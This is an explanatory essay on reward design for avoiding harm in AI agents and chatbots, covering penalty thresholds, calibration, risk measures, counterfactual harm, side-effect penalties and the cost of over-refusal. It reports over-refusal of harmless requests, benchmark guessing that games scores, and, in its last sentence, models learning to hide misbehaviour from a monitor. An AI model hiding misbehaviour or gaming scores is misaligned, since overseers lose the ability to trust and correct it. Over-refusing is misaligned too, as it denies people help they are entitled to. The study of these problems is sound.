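The expected reward for helping is above zero only when q, the chance of harm, is below 1/(1 + h). With h at 9, the best policy is to help when the chance of harm is below 10% and refuse when it is higher. A designer who finds 10% reckless can lower the limit by raising h, without adding a second channel. Setting h to 99 lowers the limit to 1%, and setting it to 999 lowers it to 0.1%.

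In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose the same arithmetic for wrong answers. They would add a line to each test question telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A t of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. Some exams already penalise mistakes, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model scores best by guessing. They argue that if the question states the threshold, one model can be the best at every threshold.

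### What the calculation assumes

The 10% limit works only if the chatbot's probabilities are calibrated, so that harm follows about 5% of the time when it estimates 5%. If harm actually follows 20% of the time at that estimate, the chatbot still helps, even though helping is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 on average. Language models are often well calibrated after learning to predict text, but Kalai and colleagues point out that they can become less calibrated after reinforcement learning, when developers apply penalties.

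Calibration can also vary by subject. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to follow a stated accuracy target by answering or abstaining. On school mathematics, their smaller model met every target they tested. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of factual questions, its accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average.

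Someone also has to set the penalty for each kind of harm. A penalty of 9 can't be right for both a rude reply and a recipe for poison. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but call this "impractical" because it depends on the problem, the application and the users. They think a somewhat arbitrary threshold is fine for a test if everyone knows it, but a threshold for harm determines how many people get hurt. If a million requests each have a 5% chance of harm, a chatbot with a penalty of 9 helps with all of them and causes about 50,000 harms, which is a good trade by this calculation.

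Finally, the penalty has to reach the model at its intended size. If graders notice only a third of harmful answers and give the rest the usual reward of 1, the limit rises from 10% to 30%. The training algorithm can also distort the penalty. In an earlier, failed attempt to train a model on stated targets, the model behaved the same whatever the target was. He et al. attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the penalty in any group of answers with only two different rewards.

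Removing the division wasn't enough, because the penalties for high targets then dominated training. He and colleagues therefore tried multiplying all the rewards for a target t by 1 − t. With a target of 90%, this changes rewards of 1 and −9 to 0.1 and −0.9, which leaves the best policy the same. But the model again failed to distinguish the targets when they used the small rewards throughout training, and the share of questions it declined swung sharply when they used only the large ones. Starting with the large rewards and gradually shrinking them worked. Training can therefore produce the wrong model even when the ratio of penalty to reward is right.

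### Weighting the worst outcomes

An agent can be more cautious if it judges an action by its worst outcomes instead of its average outcome. A common measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst fraction α of outcomes. If a request has a 5% chance of harm and h is 9, helping is worth 0.5 on average. But with α at 10%, the agent refuses, because half of the worst 10% of outcomes are harmful and they average −4 overall.

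A larger penalty would have the same effect here. An agent that considers only the worst fraction α of outcomes helps when the chance of harm is below α/(1 + h). In this example that threshold is 1%, the same as with an ordinary penalty of 99.

The two approaches give different results when outcomes are added together. Suppose the chatbot gets 10,000 of these requests a day and the designer applies the measure to the daily total. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over so many requests, so the total averages 5,000 overall and about 4,600 on the worst 10% of days. The agent now helps with every request and causes about 500 harms a day. Whether this measure makes an agent cautious therefore depends on whether the designer applies it to each answer or to the daily total.

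Risk measures are also awkward to compute. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that many don't add up from step to step, so they don't fit algorithms based on the Bellman equation. *A risk-aversion approach for the Multiobjective Stochastic Programming problem* (2020) tested risk aversion on a packing problem with uncertain pay-offs. Bad cases improved by more than the average case worsened, though the difference was smaller than one might expect, and the solutions took longer to compute.

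A related idea protects the worst objective instead of the worst outcome. A maximin rule makes the lowest-scoring objective as good as possible and ignores the rest. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, soften this rule by transforming each objective's score x and adding up the results:

$$f(x) = \ln(x+1) \ \text{ if } x > 0, \qquad f(x) = 1 - e^{-x} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

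*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) also defines a smooth version of maximin. Under Smith and colleagues' formula, a gain of 100 counts as 4.6, and a harm score of about −1.7 cancels it. Gains can still offset worse harms, but the gain required rises steeply, to about 190 million for a harm score of −3.

Smith and colleagues tested the formula in small grid worlds, where the agent got one score for its task and another for side effects. They judged the agent on a third score, hidden from it, that took off points for lasting damage. One comparison method added the two scores the agent received, and another put safety first until it reached a threshold. The table gives the average results during learning. Its last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers multiplied the side-effect score by 100.

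| Task | Plain sum | Soft maximin | Safety threshold | Plain sum, side effects × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying breakable bottles | 1.48 | 6.54 | 1.81 | 6.05 |
| Passing through doors | −0.47 | 4.38 | 3.87 | 3.95 |
| Moving a box that can get stuck | −14.97 | −10.29 | 10.76 | 10.86 |
| Carrying unbreakable bottles | 28.76 | 27.99 | 27.09 | 27.42 |

Soft maximin beat the threshold on three tasks and did far worse on the box task, where it still trailed after training, scoring 4.36 against the threshold's 40. But the plain sum with a larger penalty was within 0.1 of the best score on all four tasks after training. So these experiments show only that soft maximin can beat a badly chosen penalty. Soft maximin also needed tuning, since multiplying the side-effect score by 10 raised its result on the box task to 10.92.

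Soft maximin offers little protection against rare disasters, because Smith and colleagues apply the formula to expected values. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of −100 has an expected value of −0.1, which the formula turns into −0.105.

### Comparing harm with what would have happened

A penalty based only on bad outcomes doesn't depend on whether the agent caused them. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so penalizing each death gives them the same expected penalty. Doctors prefer the first, because the second kills some patients who would have lived without it.

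Richens and colleagues define harm as the amount by which a person would have been better off if the agent had taken a default action, such as giving no treatment:

$$\text{harm} = E\big[\max(0,\ U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})\big]$$

U is the person's utility, here 1 for survival and 0 for death. The second treatment kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived without it, so its harm is 0.1. The first treatment's harm is zero. The agent maximises utility minus λ times harm, so with λ at 1, the first treatment is worth 0.8 and the second 0.7.

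Penalising counterfactual harm also differs from risk aversion. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, even though the trade would only help her. It resizes the investment instead, or cancels it if it is risk-averse enough, because its penalty doesn't separate market fluctuations from the effects of its own actions. An assistant that penalises counterfactual harm never lowers Alice's expected return.

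Adding a penalty for deaths after the second treatment works only while the facts stay the same. If a new strain of the disease made the first treatment the deadly one, the extra penalty would push the agent towards it. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. If the person's preferences depend enough on the outcome, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes that objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely.

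Their practical example is choosing a dose of aripiprazole, a psychiatric drug, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials. A lower dose cut harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%, compared with the dose that reduces symptoms most on average. Harm here means worse symptoms than with no drug, so it leaves out side effects that the symptom score doesn't measure. Both percentages were calculated from the model, not measured in a trial of the lower dose.

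The main objection is that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A trial that recorded only who survived would show an 80% survival rate for both treatments, so the agent needs a causal model to tell them apart. If that model is wrong, the agent's estimate of harm will be wrong too.

The choice of default matters just as much. If a chatbot's default is to refuse, a refusal can never count as harm, even when someone needed urgent medical advice. If the default is to give the answer a search engine would give, repeating public information doesn't count as harm, but withholding it might. Richens and colleagues suggest choosing a default that suits the case, such as a placebo for a drug or standard practice for a medical decision. This is reasonable, but it moves part of the ethical judgement from the size of the penalty to the choice of default.

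### Penalising side effects

Measuring counterfactual harm requires knowing what people care about. Penalties for side effects are meant to work without that knowledge, by discouraging the agent from changing the world more than is necessary for its task. The designer picks a baseline state and a way to measure how much the world differs from it. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues measure how many states have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. Smashing a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, whereas moving it to another shelf is easy to undo.

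Alex Turner and colleagues instead look at how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, a method they call attainable utility preservation. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's reward becomes

$$R(s,a) - \lambda \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at some other goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. The other goals needn't be ones that anybody cares about. In SafeLife, the benchmark of living patterns, Turner and colleagues found that preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal prevented many side effects.

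Every common choice of baseline gives the agent some bad incentive:

| Baseline | Bad incentive for a delivery robot |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Stopping other people from changing things, such as blocking a shopkeeper who is moving a display |
| The world as it would be if the robot had never acted | Undoing its own good work, such as saving a parcel from a river for a reward and then throwing it back |
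| The world as it would be if the robot did nothing from now on | Leaving its own mess, such as a door it opened |

Smith and colleagues' door task shows the last problem. The agent can take a corridor in 10 moves, go through the doors and leave them open in 6, or close them behind it in 8, which is what the researchers want. They penalise the agent for as long as any door is open, which amounts to comparing the world with its starting state. If the penalty applied only to the change made by each action, the agent would be penalised once for opening a door and gain nothing by closing it. It might even be penalised again, because closing a door is also a change. But a penalty for any open door would also encourage the agent to shut doors that people had opened.

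Measuring an agent's abilities is also a poor substitute for measuring harm. Turner and colleagues' formula penalizes gaining an ability as much as losing one. This discourages an agent from gathering power, which may be useful, but it could also penalize a robot as much for picking up a key as for breaking a vase. Insulting a customer might bring no penalty, because the robot can still do everything it could before. Side-effect penalties therefore seem best suited to damage that nobody thought to list, alongside explicit penalties for known harms.

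### Rewarding good conduct instead

All these proposals specify what the agent should avoid. In *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, Turner argues that it is better to train an agent to want something good. He compares a penalty for killing with the way a baby might come to like juice. The baby first learns to drink juice in front of her. Later, she turns and sees juice nearby, drinks it, and learns to look around for it. Later still, she wanders close to some juice and learns to go and find it. Each success reinforces the behaviour that led to it, so a simple reflex develops into a set of plans.

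A rule against killing gets less reinforcement, because nothing happens when the agent obeys it. Avoiding an expected penalty may reinforce the rule a little, but Turner expects it to stay simple while the agent's other goals become more sophisticated and lead the agent to find ways round it. He concludes on his website, turntrout, that designers should create an agent that wants to protect, save and help people. Turner presents this as a guess about how learning works, and no experiment has tested it directly.

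Commenters on his essay suggested that how a value develops depends on how often the agent's choices affect its reward. A positive value can also stop developing, because someone who always carries juice gets no further practice at finding it. And in a place where people die easily, an agent would have to plan carefully to avoid killing anyone, which might make the prohibition on killing more sophisticated.

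Another argument for positive goals is geometric, and Malcolm Ocean summarizes it as "awayness can't aim". Suppose you want someone to stop at an exact spot, and you can place markers that they walk either towards or away from. One attractive marker on the spot is enough. Repelling markers have to surround the spot, which takes two in a corridor, at least three in an open field, at least four in the air, and at least d + 1 in d dimensions. Someone who starts outside the ring of markers will probably avoid it. A language model's possible answers vary in far more than three ways, so penalties alone would be a clumsy way to specify a good one.

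The blog post *Positive Feedback is More Efficient Than Negative Feedback* (2025) makes a similar case, but its example is a simple space with "no particular hazards", and hazards are the reason for prohibiting harm. If a field has one pit and walkers may go anywhere else, the natural choice is to put a repelling marker at the pit. An attractive marker would needlessly send every walker to the same place.

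Some prohibitions are much easier to state than good conduct. "Don't explain how to make nerve gas" is short and fairly clear, but nobody can fully describe a good answer to every chemistry question. Rewarding a positive goal can also backfire. A robot rewarded for each pedestrian it protects might herd people indoors or create dangers to rescue them from. A reward for helping doesn't replace a rule against harm, because a person can avoid harming others without helping anyone.

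For language models, the two approaches work well together. OpenAI's safe-completion training gives a higher reward for useful safety advice than for a bare refusal, and no reward for a severe violation. This gives the model a rewarded alternative to the harmful answer.

### The cost of harsh penalties

A harsher penalty for harm makes a chatbot refuse more requests, and most of the newly refused requests are harmless. Suppose 1,000 requests each have a 2% chance of harm. With a penalty h of 9, the chatbot helps with all of them, and about 20 answers do harm. With h at 99, it refuses all of them, which prevents those 20 harms but denies help to about 980 people with harmless requests. Refusing them all is right if each harm really is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, but it is a serious mistake if the designer picked 99 just to be safe.

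He and colleagues measured this kind of trade-off when they raised the accuracy target from 10% to 90%, which raises the penalty for a mistake from 0.11 to 9 times the reward for a right answer. Their smaller model went from declining about 19% of questions to declining about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. For every 100 questions, this works out as follows:

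| Accuracy target | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 26 | 19 |
| 90% | 41 | 10 | 49 |

The higher target removed about 16 wrong answers and 14 right ones, and the model still fell short of 90% accuracy. By contrast, raising a low target on hard competition mathematics removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones. The model faces a similar trade-off when deciding whether to refuse a request as dangerous, although that is different from declining a question for lack of knowledge.

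How often a model refuses harmless requests doesn't depend only on how strict the penalty is. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of training a DeepSeek model. The model was about equally safe after either method, but it refused many harmless requests after ordinary GRPO and hardly any after the method that also gave it safe answers to imitate.

Researchers have also found that when harsh penalties apply only to the harm a monitor detects, they can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it.
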